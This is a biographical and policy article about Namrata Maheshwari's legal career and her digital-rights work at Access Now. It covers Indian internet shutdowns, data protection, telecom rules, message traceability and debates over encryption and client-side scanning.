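# Namrata Maheshwari: legal career and policy work at Access Now

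## Who is Namrata Maheshwari, and how did she reach her present post?

Namrata Maheshwari is a lawyer, qualified in India, who works on internet policy. In November 2026 she was Asia Pacific Policy Manager and Global Encryption Policy Lead at Access Now, an international non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, such as privacy and free expression online. According to her Access Now staff page, *Namrata Maheshwari*, she leads the organisation's policy and advocacy work across the Asia Pacific region and its encryption policy work worldwide. Both roles involve dealing with governments, companies and other campaign groups over the rules that govern the internet.

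Access Now describes its work in an undated fact sheet as technical support for people at risk, policy work, advocacy, grants to grassroots groups, legal interventions and events. It provides the technical support through a 24-hour Digital Security Helpline, and its events include RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Its staff work from fifteen cities, including Delhi, Manila and Melbourne in the region Maheshwari now covers.

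The helpline gives her policy work evidence about the people internet laws affect. Maheshwari drew on it in a workshop at the 2022 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. In the captioned transcript, the IGF's *Is encryption a human right?* (2022), she reported a significant increase in cases from places in social or political crisis, many involving the online accounts of arrested activists. She said helpline staff had also seen a large rise in the use of encryption tools, especially among civil society groups and human rights defenders, but she gave no figures for either increase.

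### End-to-end encryption

Encryption uses a key, a piece of secret data, to turn a readable message into scrambled text that only someone with the right key can turn back. How much protection this gives depends on who holds the keys. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report on moderating content in encrypted services, sorts the common arrangements on that basis.

When a web browser encrypts traffic to a website, the web server has the decryption key. Eavesdroppers on the network see nothing useful, but the company that operates the server can read everything. Encrypting stored files protects them against someone who breaks into a data centre, unless the intruder also obtains the key. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message, and only the sender and the authorised recipients have the keys. The company in the middle can carry, store and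 back up the encrypted text but cannot read it.

The company running an ordinary end-to-end encrypted service cannot read users' messages, but Kamara and colleagues note that it can see that one user messaged another. Neeti Biyani of the Internet Society, who spoke alongside Maheshwari at the IGF workshop, pointed out that people also use end-to-end encryption for email, cloud storage and data transfers.

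Governments object to encryption because a company that cannot read messages cannot hand them to the police. In 2020 seven governments jointly called for greater law enforcement access to encrypted communications. Four of them, India, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, are in the Asia Pacific, so the encryption and Asia Pacific halves of Maheshwari's post overlap a good deal.

### Legal training and practice

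Maheshwari trained first as a general lawyer. *Namrata Maheshwari*, an undated profile on the NS Foundation site, gives the fullest account of her education. She received a BA LLB (Hons) in 2016 from Jindal Global Law School, a private law school near Delhi, where she held the Shallu Jindal Scholarship for Outstanding Women. The BA LLB is an Indian degree, normally of five years, that combines arts subjects with law and gives graduates the qualification they need to enter the profession.

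Maheshwari earned her second degree, an LLM (a postgraduate law degree), from Columbia Law School in New York in 2020. She focused on technology policy and digital governance, and was named a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an honour Columbia gives for high academic achievement.

She probably practised law between her two degrees. She worked at a corporate law firm in India, where she specialised in mergers and acquisitions, then moved to litigation and handled civil and commercial cases before Indian courts. The biographies give the order of these jobs but no dates. She graduated in 2016, and a one-year LLM that ended in 2020 would have begun in 2019, which leaves about three years for practice. None of the biographies names the firm, the courts in which she appeared or the cases she argued.

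Tech Policy Press' undated contributor biography, *Namrata Maheshwari*, adds that she is enrolled with the bar council, which is a condition of practising as an advocate in India. This is what "India-qualified" means in her other biographies. None of them mentions admission to the bar in the United States, which an LLM alone does not confer.

Nothing in this early record concerns the internet. She turned to technology policy at Columbia, and her first known publication on the subject dates from the year she completed her degree there.

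### Work for the Center for Democracy and Technology

That publication came from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, D.C., with a second office in Brussels, that tries to shape technology policy in favour of democratic values. According to her Tech Policy Press biography, Maheshwari worked there as a consultant, mainly on the Freedom, Security and Technology Project. The biography doesn't date the consultancy, but the bibliography in Kamara and colleagues' CDT report helps to date it, as it lists three pieces under her name.

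CDT published the first piece on 23 June 2020. Maheshwari, its sole author, argued that a traceability rule in Brazil's proposed "fake news" law would undermine users' privacy and freedom of expression. Such a rule requires a messaging service to identify who first sent a given message. The other two pieces are a two-part series from 2021 on India's new rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry what other people post. She wrote the first part with Emma Llansó, who directed CDT's Free Expression Project, and the second with Greg Nojeim, a senior counsel who co-directed its Security and Surveillance Project. Their shared title states the conclusion that the rules "Imperil Free Expression, Privacy and Security".

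Traceability would give the police only a name, but the system needed to find that name raises difficulties. Kamara and colleagues describe a 2019 design by the researchers Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart that shows what tracing requires inside an encrypted service. Suppose that user A sends a message to B, who forwards it to C.

1. A's app picks a random tracing key and uses it to make a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fits this message and no other. The key and the seal travel to B with the message.
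2. When B forwards the message, B's app picks a second key and encrypts A's key with it. The result is a pointer from B back to A.
3. If C reports the message, the platform uses B's key to recover A's key, checks A's seal, and has found the source.

The contents of a message stay private until somebody reports it. The platform then also learns the content of messages further along the chain that nobody reported directly, and a malicious recipient can expose everyone who passed the message on by reporting it. Kamara and colleagues concluded that user reports and analyzing metadata (data about a message, such as its time and sender) were the methods most likely to preserve the guarantees of encryption. The other detection techniques they examined, including tracing, undermined those guarantees. Maheshwari had reached a similar view of the Brazilian proposal a year earlier, from a legal perspective.

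The two pieces on India also help date her change of employer. India issued the intermediary rules in February 2021, so she and her co-authors wrote between then and August, when CDT's report came out. The earliest item that Access Now lists on her staff page is a post from 26 May 2021 criticising the Indian government's defence of the same rules. A move in the spring of 2021 would fit these dates, but this is an inference. She may have joined Access Now some time before the post appeared, or the organisation may have added her name to it later. The dates do show that she continued to work on the same subject after changing employer.

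### Titles at Access Now

At the 2022 forum, the moderator, Anastasia Vladimirova, introduced Maheshwari as Access Now's Asia-Pacific counsel (the IGF captions read "Council", evidently an error) and the coordinator of its global work on encryption. An undated speaker's profile from CPDP, the annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, gives her title as Policy Counsel and describes her as coordinating the encryption work and as having led policy and advocacy in South Asia. The two titles may well refer to the same job, since a moderator might not use someone's exact job title.

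Tech Policy Press and the NS Foundation's *Namrata Maheshwari* both give her next known title as Senior Policy Counsel and Encryption Policy Lead. By then she was leading the encryption work she had earlier coordinated. Her regional brief was still South Asia, and according to Tech Policy Press it covered data protection, the governance of online content, cybersecurity, surveillance, internet shutdowns and emerging technology. Neither biography is dated, so neither shows when she was promoted.

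Maheshwari then went from a counsel's title covering part of the Asia Pacific to a manager's title covering all of it. On an older copy of her staff page, Access Now lists her as Asia Pacific Policy Manager (interim) and Encryption Policy Lead, leading policy and advocacy across the region. Her present title drops "interim" and adds "Global" before "Encryption Policy Lead". The description of her duties is almost identical in both versions, so her latest promotion looks like the confirmation of a job she was already doing.

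Access Now spreads the list of items over several web pages and puts her current title at the top of each. The page that begins in July 2022, for instance, carries her present title, although she was a counsel at the time. The interim title in the older copy is therefore the one she held on the day someone saved that copy, which may be later than August 2023, the date of its newest item. The copy shows only that the interim appointment came before November 2026.

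### Authorship and the staff page

The same list also includes texts that cannot be her individual work. It has dozens of entries, running from May 2021 to September 2026, and some are joint statements or letters. In July 2022 Access Now listed a statement in which it joined a coalition of organisations against amendments to India's IT Rules, the 2021 rules on the duties of online platforms and digital media. The entries for September 2026 include an open letter from European civil society organisations about a Canadian surveillance bill. Such a letter expresses the shared position of its signatories, and the list does not show who drafted it.

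Translations are also listed under Maheshwari's name. In August 2021 Access Now published a post with ten facts to counter myths about encryption, followed by Spanish and Portuguese versions in September, and all three appear as separate entries on her page. The page also lists a Hindi press release on internet shutdowns and several formal submissions, which are written responses that organisations send to public consultations. Four of these are dated 28 September 2024, each on a different set of draft Indian telecommunications rules. She may have written them all, edited a colleague's drafts, or approved them as the person responsible for policy in the region, but the page doesn't show which.

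The list is good evidence of the subjects Access Now associates with her. These are far broader than her titles suggest and include spyware, press freedom, data protection and AI, in countries from Pakistan to Australia. Other sources are more reliable for her own words and opinions. The CDT bibliography names who wrote each piece, and the forum transcript attributes each remark to a speaker, though the captions may contain errors. Newspaper articles carry a byline, and according to Tech Policy Press, she writes opinion pieces for national and international outlets. A press release or submission counts as hers only if she signed it or the text names her as its author. Otherwise the position is Access Now's or the coalition's, and her part in it is unknown.

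## What has she worked on in India and the wider region?

Most of Maheshwari's regional work responds to government actions or proposals. When a ministry asks for comments on a draft, Access Now sends a submission. If there is no consultation, or the measure is already in force, it issues a press statement or signs an open letter with other groups. The same arguments also appear in newspaper opinion articles. Most of these texts present the position of the organisation or a coalition, but journalists and press releases also quote her by name on shutdowns and election advertising.

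### Internet shutdowns

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or of particular online services, usually ordered by a government. Access Now tracks shutdowns with the #KeepItOn coalition, which about 70 organisations launched at RightsCon in San Francisco in 2016. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) put the coalition's membership at more than 366 organisations in 106 countries.

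The coalition combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts. Its totals are minimums, since some shutdowns go unreported, and it revises old figures when new evidence turns up. It counts incidents without weighting them by length or by the number of people cut off. The United States has one entry for 2025, for a 14-hour suspension of TikTok and its sister apps. Equatorial Guinea, where the island of Annobón has had no internet since July 2024, also has one.

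India had the most internet shutdowns of any country every year from 2018 to 2023. Access Now's *Five years in a row* (2023) records at least 84 in India in 2022, 49 of them in Jammu and Kashmir, and its *Unabashed and unabated* (2024) records at least 116 in 2023. The share lasting five days or more rose from 15% to over 41%. In the north-eastern state of Manipur, where two ethnic groups were in conflict, about 3.2 million people went without normal internet access for 212 days.

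By 2025, India's count of internet shutdowns had fallen to 65, the lowest since 2017. Myanmar had the most that year, at least 95, according to Access Now's *One region, half the world’s shutdowns* (2026). The Asia Pacific had 195 of the 313 shutdowns recorded worldwide.

Indian law permits internet shutdowns under certain conditions. Janata Weekly's *Why India Leads the World in Internet Shutdowns*, a reprint of a 2023 article from the news site Scroll.in, sets out the rules as they then stood. Senior officials could suspend telecom services in a "public emergency" or for "public safety" by issuing a written order with reasons, which a committee of three officials had to review within five days. District magistrates also ordered shutdowns under a general power to prevent disorder. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about Kashmir, that a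 shutdown must be necessary and proportionate, that it cannot be indefinite, and that the government must publish the order. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days, but officials in Manipur extended the shutdown there by issuing a new order every five days.

Maheshwari told Scroll.in that most internet shutdowns in India violate the *Anuradha Bhasin* guidelines. She blamed a "sense of impunity", saying that officials faced no consequences for ignoring the ruling and that courts had not clearly imposed any. When judges asked a government what procedure it had followed, she said, they got no clear answer.

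The authorities justify shutdowns mainly on grounds of public order. *Manipur's Digital Blackout* (Internet Society, 2023) reports that the Manipur state government cited "anti-national" activities and the spread of misinformation. A false rumour can get people killed during ethnic violence, but a shutdown also blocks accurate news and stops people calling for help online. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that shutdowns disproportionately harm people in poverty, who depend on government food and work programmes that increasingly run over the internet. Radhika Jhalani of the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian non-profit, told Scroll.in that there was no evidence that shutdowns help control unrest, and Human Rights Watch takes the same view.

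The lack of evidence matters under the *Anuradha Bhasin* test, which requires a government to show that a shutdown is necessary, but it doesn't prove that no shutdown has ever calmed a riot. Many shutdowns have little to do with violence. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, identified 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir between January 2020 and December 2022. Officials imposed 54 of them over protests, 37 to stop cheating in exams, 18 over communal violence and 18 over other law and order concerns. In March 2022 the Calcutta High Court lifted an exam shutdown. A lawyer at IFF knew of no other case in which a court had halted one.

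In an April 2023 letter, Access Now and its partners asked the Indian government to publish every internet shutdown order, including those from earlier years, and to overhaul the law. A parliamentary committee had already criticised the use of shutdowns for routine policing and exams, and complained in February 2023 that the government had ignored its advice. A year after the letter, Access Now reported that officials were still failing to publish orders.

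Commenting on the 2025 figures, Maheshwari called it "disingenuous" for governments to champion innovation while denying millions of people access to the digital world. An article in The Indian Express on 7 September 2023, just before India hosted the G20 summit, has a similar theme. Its headline contrasts shutdowns with the promise of "Digital India", the government's programme for moving public services online. Maheshwari probably wrote the article, alone or with colleagues, because Access Now lists it on her staff page, but the page doesn't name an author.

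### Data protection

India had no general data protection law until August 2023, when Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The Act requires an organisation to have a person's consent, or another permitted ground, before processing their digital personal data. It also provides for a Data Protection Board that can impose fines. The government's stated aim in the preamble was to recognise both people's right to protect their data and the need to process it for lawful purposes.

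Access Now responded to the bill with a press statement on 3 August and an analysis the next day. It concluded that the bill "does far more to threaten privacy than to protect it". Critics of the law object mainly to its treatment of the state. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any of its agencies on grounds that include security and public order. An exempt agency can collect and keep personal data without the duties that bind a private company. The government also appoints the board's members, so the board is a doubtful check on government departments.

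Parliament left much of the detail to be set by rules, including what people must be told when asked for consent. The government published a draft in January 2025, and Access Now lists its submission under 11 March. The final rules followed in November 2025, and most of the duties on companies were set to begin eighteen months later. No submission on the rules could have removed the exemption for state agencies, because it is in the Act, which only Parliament can change.

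### Cybersecurity and telecoms

In April 2022 CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued a set of cybersecurity directions without a public consultation. They apply to a wide range of businesses, from internet providers and data centres to social media platforms. EFF (2022), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group in the United States, describes the main duties:

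- Companies must report a cybersecurity incident within six hours of detecting it. The European Union's data protection law allows 72 hours for data breaches.
- They must keep logs of their computer systems in India for 180 days.
- Providers of data centres, cloud services and virtual private networks (VPNs) must record customers' names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They must keep these records for at least five years, even after a customer leaves.

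The last duty, which requires VPN providers to keep customer records, caused the most trouble. A VPN sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider's server, which passes it on to the wider internet. The user's internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN, and the website sees the VPN server's address instead of the user's. This hides the user only as long as the VPN provider keeps no record linking the two addresses. The records required under the directions could help identify the user, which makes them equally useful to investigators and to anyone who steals them.

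The government said it needed the directions to defend India against cyberattacks, protect the security of the state and prevent computer crime. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, said public consultation was unnecessary because the directions had "no effect on citizens". This claim is hard to reconcile with a duty to record the name and address of everyone who buys a VPN subscription. Industry groups conceded that internet providers already collected such information, but said extending the duty to cloud and VPN companies would be burdensome.

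On 1 June 2022, Access Now joined a coalition that asked CERT-In to withdraw the directions. On 27 June, it backed cybersecurity experts who wanted the agency to postpone them for consultation. The directions took effect the next day. CERT-In clarified that they did not cover corporate VPNs, which helped businesses but not private users. Many consumer VPN companies responded by serving Indian customers from servers in places such as Singapore and London. SnTHostings, a small Indian provider represented by IFF, sued, arguing that the rules violated privacy and exceeded the agency's legal powers.

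VPN restrictions have since tightened in parts of India. In December 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPN use for two months. Rosson and Anthonio cite reports that police penalised around 800 people, in some cases after searching their phones for banned apps.

India's Parliament passed the Telecommunications Act in December 2023, within days of its introduction. The government presented it as a modern replacement for the country's colonial telegraph laws, but Access Now called the bill "rushed" and a threat to open and secure internet access. When parts of the Act came into force in June 2024, Access Now asked the government to amend the law and to consult civil society before writing the rules.

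The Department of Telecommunications did consult on the rules, which led to the four submissions of 28 September 2024. They covered draft rules on suspending telecom services, intercepting messages, telecom cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. In each, Access Now asked the department to consult again after reviewing the first comments. The department instead issued final versions of all four sets by December. The suspension rules replaced those of 2017 as the legal basis for internet shutdowns, but they kept the 15-day limit and left the review of orders to a committee of officials. Governments can still prolong a shutdown by renewing their orders, as Manipur's did.

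### Online speech

Social media companies in India have "safe harbour", which means they are not legally liable for what users post if they meet certain conditions. The IT Rules set many of those conditions, so the government can put pressure on every large platform at once by changing the rules. In April 2023 it added its own fact-checking unit, with the power to decide whether posts about the central government's business were fake, false or misleading. A platform that left up a post the unit had flagged risked losing its protection.

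The government justified the amendment by citing the spread of false news. Critics objected that the government would be judging the truth of claims about itself, and that a company facing liability would remove a post rather than defend it. In May 2023, for World Press Freedom Day, Access Now and its partners called on the government to withdraw the amendment.

Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about whether the amendment was constitutional. The Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024 while the case went on, and a third High Court judge later struck it down. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, welcomed the result but argued that the court had dealt with the government's right to label information false and missed the larger problem, the government's ability to get speech removed by threatening the platform's legal protection.

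Later events support this. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes draft amendments that would require platforms to follow official advisories, guidelines and standard operating procedures to keep safe harbour. In February 2026 the government had already cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, which leaves companies little time to check whether a demand is lawful.

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act also lets the government order companies to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. In May 2025, during an armed conflict with Pakistan, the government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts. On 9 May, Access Now protested that these included accounts of journalists, human rights organisations and independent media. X blocked the accounts within India but said publicly that it disagreed with the demands.

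A government may need to act against some content in wartime, but it is hard to check whether it did so properly. Under a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, officials must give written reasons for a block, notify the user if they can identify them, and let the user respond. Human Rights Watch found that the government issues its orders in secret and that users generally get neither an explanation nor a chance to object. Blocking a whole account also blocks its lawful posts, including any the owner writes later.

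### Election advertising on YouTube

Maheshwari has criticised platforms for removing too little content, as well as governments for removing too much. Before India's 2024 general election, Access Now and the campaign group Global Witness tested whether YouTube would accept advertisements that broke its own rules on election misinformation. Access Now and Global Witness' *Votes will not be counted* (2024) describes how researchers wrote 16 short pieces of false election content, more than half of them specific to India, and translated them into Hindi and Telugu. They turned the resulting 48 texts, in three languages, into simple videos and submitted them through three accounts in February and March 2024.

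YouTube approved all 48 advertisements, including one that told women they could vote by text message and another that said votes by people over 50 would be counted twice. The researchers set a distant publication date, waited up to a day for YouTube's review, and withdrew the advertisements before anyone could see them.

In Global Witness' *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election* (2024), Maheshwari said that platforms had "made tall promises about safeguarding electoral integrity" and that YouTube had failed to apply its own policies. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that none of the ads had run, that an approved ad could still fail later checks, and that the researchers had deleted theirs before those checks.

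Google is right that the test could measure only the first stage of review. Access Now and Global Witness responded that an advertiser can publish within hours, so a later check may come too late to prevent harm. They have stronger evidence in a similar Global Witness test before the 2022 US midterm elections, when YouTube rejected every advertisement, in English and Spanish, and banned the channel. YouTube was therefore able to catch such material before publication. Language alone can't explain the difference, since a third of the approved Indian advertisements were in English. But the tests were two years apart and used different texts, so they don't show what caused the difference.

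Access Now's list for Maheshwari also includes "YouTube and Facebook let India down during the Lok Sabha election", an article in the Indian business newspaper Mint dated 26 June 2024, just after the election for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. As with the Indian Express article, the listing gives no byline. The YouTube test may well be the evidence for the headline's claim about YouTube. Two groups that weren't involved in that test, India Civil Watch International and Eko, ran a separate one on Facebook. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reported that Facebook approved 14 of their 22 advertisements containing hate speech and disinformation. The headline doesn't show whether the article relied on either test.

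### Sri Lanka, Pakistan, Nepal and Bangladesh

Access Now's work in neighbouring countries mostly responds to political crises. In May 2022, during Sri Lanka's economic and political crisis, it joined a coalition that asked the authorities and telecom companies to keep the internet running. It made similar appeals to Pakistan in May 2023 and December 2024. Access Now's *Weapons of control, shields of impunity* (2023) recorded one shutdown in Pakistan in 2022. There were 22 in 2024 and at least 20 in 2025.

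Nepal banned TikTok in November 2023, and Access Now called on the government to lift the ban and publish its new directives for social media companies. In 2025 the government blocked at least 26 platforms in a dispute over registration rules. Mass protests followed, in which more than 75 people died and over 2,000 were injured. The government lifted the block within days.

In November 2023, Access Now and the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, commented on a draft data protection law in Bangladesh. Access Now protested when the authorities cut internet access during the student demonstrations of July 2024, and in February 2025 it joined other groups in pressing the interim government to base its new digital laws on human rights. Later that year, Bangladesh proposed legislation that would ban internet shutdowns altogether.

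## What does she argue about encryption, and where has she argued it?

The fullest record of Maheshwari's own views on encryption is the transcript of the 2022 Internet Governance Forum workshop, which she joined online. When the moderator asked about recent threats to encryption, she said governments in different regions justify their proposals in much the same way and gave four reasons for opposing those proposals.

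She first disputed the idea that people must give up privacy to be safe online. The IGF captions garble part of her answer, but she called privacy and safety "mutually reinforcing" and said neither could meaningfully exist without the other. Second, she said that nobody has end-to-end encryption that "allows access when necessary", and that a platform that creates even a slight possibility of bypassing its encryption loses all the privacy and security the encryption promised. Third, she argued that investigators have other ways to identify criminals and prevent crime that do less harm to human rights. Finally, she said that most of these proposals lacked "demonstrable research" showing that breaking encryption would make people safer.

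The workshop's title was a question about whether encryption is a human right. Maheshwari preferred to treat access to encrypted channels as part of existing rights, such as privacy, free expression and assembly. She reasoned that campaigners might spend years winning a right to encryption and then have to start again when a stronger technology replaced it.

She also objected to the common assurance that the authorities would use a new power only in the "rarest of rare cases". She said that citizens would still depend on the government's good intentions, and that the point of policy is to prevent arbitrary use whatever those intentions are. She agreed with a Dutch official who urged campaigners to talk more about encryption's value to national security.

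The transcript is better evidence of a public appearance than her CPDP speaker's profile, which lists no panel.

### Traceability and the "first originator"

Maheshwari named traceability rules in Brazil, India and Bangladesh as examples of the threat. India's duty is in Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules. It applies to large services that mainly carry messages, such as WhatsApp, and requires them to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. An order would work roughly like this:

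1. A court, or an official with powers under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, issues an order about a particular message. The rule allows this only for certain serious offences, including those against state security or public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. The authorities may not issue an order if a less intrusive method would work.
2. The company matches the message to its records. It needs a copy to do so, which the police would usually get from somebody who received it.
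3. The company names the first person who sent it. If that person is abroad, the rule treats the first sender within India as the originator. The company does not have to hand over the contents of any message.

An encrypted service normally lacks the records it would need for the second step. One way to create them is with hashes, short strings of characters that a program calculates from a text or file. Identical inputs always give the same hash. The app could hash each message before encrypting it, and the company could store the hash with the sender's identity and the time. To answer an order, the company would hash the police's copy and look for the earliest match. Another method is tagging, in which the app attaches a label that identifies the first sender and stays with the message when people forward it.

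Both methods affect people who will never come under suspicion, because the company can't know in advance which message an order will concern. Heloisa Massaro, director of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, explained the problem in the Internet Society's *What would an encryption-friendly platform regulation look like?* (2024). Brazil's draft law covered only messages that spread widely, but a company can't predict which ones will, so it would have to keep metadata on every message until the period set by the law had passed.

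Massaro also doubted that tracing would find the right person. When someone downloads a video from one app and uploads it to another, they appear as the originator on the second app. A small edit also defeats exact hashing because it changes the hash. Under the Indian rule, someone who merely forwarded a message from abroad could count as its originator.

Riana Pfefferkorn, then a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, went further in *New intermediary rules jeopardize the security of Indian internet users*, published by Brookings, arguing that a service cannot comply with the rule and still provide end-to-end encryption. Whether she is right depends on what one expects encryption to do. The design by Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart shows that a service can trace messages without reading all of them. But if a company stores hashes of messages, anyone who obtains the hashes can test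 a guess at what a message says. Someone who has the text of a leaflet, for example, can find out who sent it. In its 2022 letter *Impact of client side scanning on end-to-end encryption and human rights*, Access Now said that only the sender and intended recipients should be able to "view, access, or infer content". Hashing fails that test even though the messages remain encrypted.

WhatsApp challenged Rule 4(2) in the Delhi High Court in 2021. According to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*, the company argued that the rule violates the right to privacy and goes beyond the Act under which the government made it. WhatsApp also asked the court to rule out criminal liability for failing to comply.

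The case has moved slowly. In March 2024 the Supreme Court transferred other challenges to the IT Rules to Delhi, according to Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024). At a hearing that April, the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue. WhatsApp's lawyer replied that no such rule existed anywhere else, "not even in Brazil", Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024) reports. The court put the case off until August 2024. It was still pending two years later, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To- End Encryption?* (2026).

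Brazil had by then dropped the proposal that Maheshwari criticised in her first piece for CDT. Its Congress never passed the 2020 bill, and a rewritten version in 2023 left out traceability. Massaro credited campaigners with gains, but she thought the bill failed mainly because of political tensions in Congress.

### Client-side scanning

Client-side scanning means checking content on a user's device, before the app encrypts and sends it or after the app receives and decrypts it. Access Now's July 2025 post *Why client-side scanning on encrypted platforms is a lose-lose proposition* sets out the organization's objections. The post has no byline, but Access Now lists it on Maheshwari's staff page.

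The usual proposal is to detect images of child sexual abuse that investigators have already identified. When a user attaches a photo, software on the phone turns it into a hash and compares it with the hashes of those images, in a database on the phone or on a server. If nothing matches, the app encrypts and sends the photo as usual. If there is a match, the system can flag the photo for review. Supporters think this respects privacy because nobody needs to look at photos that don't match.

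Access Now concedes that client-side scanning may preserve some technical properties of end-to-end encryption, because it happens before the encryption starts. But it argues that scanning still defeats encryption's purpose of keeping the conversation confidential. Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* similarly describes the technique as a way of "going around" encryption.

Some objections concern security. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate hashes to force a match or avoid one, so a criminal could hide an illegal image or frame an innocent person. An outside body could also change the database, and the phone's owner would have no control over it. Access Now expects that authoritarian governments would eventually add political material to the database or use the system to find dissidents. The matching process would not prevent this, because the software compares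 hashes the same way whatever the images show.

In the post, a phone with such software is a potential "bug in our pocket", a phrase that echoes the title of a paper by fourteen security specialists. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) examined scanning as an alternative to weakening encryption or giving the police decryption keys. It concluded that scanning neither ensures that the authorities can prevent crime nor prevents unwarranted surveillance, according to *Client-side scanning is like bugs in our pockets*, a summary from EPFL, one of the universities involved.

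Access Now's claim that no "technically feasible" method exists is less convincing. Apple announced a scanning system for its own devices in 2021 and later withdrew it after criticism, so a company can evidently design one. The claim makes more sense if "feasible" means possible without introducing a weakness, which is how Access Now then explains it.

Its example of a false match is a father who came under suspicion of child abuse after sharing pictures of his son for medical advice. This appears to be a 2022 case in which Google flagged photos that the father's phone had copied to the company's cloud. The case shows how much harm a false match can do, but it gives little evidence of the error rate of scanning on a phone. For that, Access Now relies on a European Parliament study, which found that every available system had a high error rate.

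### The case for access

A British official in the audience at the 2022 workshop, whom the captions identify only as Alex, told the panel about a man whom a UK court had sentenced in 2021 to a long prison term for abusing hundreds of children online. Messages that Meta gave to investigators were vital to the conviction. The official said the man would have escaped conviction and would still be abusing children if Meta had already introduced end-to-end encryption. He said his government supported encryption and did not want backdoors, but he asked whether anyone had done enough to find ways to detect abuse images in encrypted channels.

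India has similar reasons for wanting access. *Understanding the Encryption Debate in India* (Burman and Jha, 2021) reports that the country records the highest number of child pornography cases in the world. False rumours online have led to lynchings, and terrorists have planned attacks over encrypted services. Online fraud has since become another reason. *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures* (Anjum, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court told WhatsApp and similar companies to explain what they would do about "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pose as police officers and frighten people into paying.

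The British case is a problem for Maheshwari's claim that privacy and safety reinforce each other, which may be true of the public as a whole but isn't true of every child. Encryption protects children from people who would intercept their messages or steal their data, but it can also protect their abusers. Investigators could still read the messages on a victim's phone, though they would have to find the victim first.

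She came close to accepting this when she answered questions, saying that "everything has a negative use case". She complained that governments count only the harm encryption enables. She said people have also died because they had no secure way to communicate and somebody tracked them down. She gave no cases or figures, so her answer doesn't show which harm is greater.

Her argument about authorised access is better supported. Burman and Jha report that most experts know of no way to weaken encryption for particular police purposes while keeping everyone else as secure as before. A thief who stole a key made for the police could use it too. The argument applies less directly to tracing and scanning, which can work without giving the police a key. Their danger comes from what the company stores and who controls the list of prohibited images.

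Other investigative methods vary in usefulness. Pfefferkorn pointed out that email, cloud backups and metadata usually lack end-to-end encryption, so companies can hand them over in readable form. Burman and Jha list what each messaging service collects. WhatsApp's records include a user's contacts, groups, IP address and the numbers the user has chatted with. Signal has little more than the dates a user registered and last connected. Metadata is therefore a fair substitute for message content in some investigations involving WhatsApp, but it is almost useless in those involving Signal.

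Police can also infiltrate a criminal network. In SFLC.in's *Rights, Risks and the Future of Encryption* (2025), Tom Bowman of CDT cites EncroChat and Sky ECC, two encrypted phone services that criminals used, as examples of police succeeding without weakening ordinary encryption. Such operations take skill and money, and Maheshwari called for investment in police capacity. Indian investigators also can't get content stored in the United States within a reasonable time, and weakening encryption would not speed up their requests for it.

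Her demand for research is fair, but neither side can easily meet it. The British conviction shows that access to messages can help catch a dangerous man, but a law against strong encryption might not reduce abuse overall, because offenders could move to services that ignored it. Pfefferkorn notes that Al-Qaeda built its own encrypted software as early as 2007. Less organised criminals might well stay on the popular apps, and nobody on the panel offered evidence of how many would leave.

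Engineers can work out whether a system could let in only the police, or how often a scanner would be wrong. People who accept their answers can still disagree about how much risk to millions of users is acceptable in order to convict more child abusers. Courts treat this as a question of proportionality. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a Russian duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because compliance risked weakening encryption for all users. The judgment doesn't bind Indian courts, and the Delhi High Court may decide differently about a rule that requires disclosing only a sender's name.

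### Campaigns in Australia and Canada

In its July 2025 post, Access Now named Australia as one of the places where client-side scanning was gaining political support. Online safety proposals there and in the UK required platforms to take certain measures, but excused them from some that were not "technically feasible". Access Now's view is that this exemption should cover scanning an encrypted service. But the exemption offers little protection if a regulator takes "feasible" to mean only that a company could build the system.

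Laws of this kind tend to spread from one country to another. Bowman told the SFLC.in panel that Australia had borrowed from the UK's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 for its 2018 law on access to communications, and that Canada was now considering the same provisions. Canada's first attempt was Bill C-2. In the Global Encryption Coalition's *Open Letter* (2025), civil society groups, companies and security experts, including coalition members, asked the government to withdraw it.

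The Global Encryption Coalition campaigns against policies that threaten encryption. Mallory Knodel, then CDT's chief technology officer, said at the 2022 forum that it was made up mostly of civil society groups, with some small companies, academics and technical advisers. She did not list the members, and Maheshwari did not say whether Access Now was one of them.

Canada's government then introduced Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which would require communications companies to build ways for authorities to obtain data and would let the government order them to keep metadata. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) records that the committee had at most 30 minutes to go through the bill clause by clause. The House's version capped metadata retention at six months, according to The Dispute Index's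 *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

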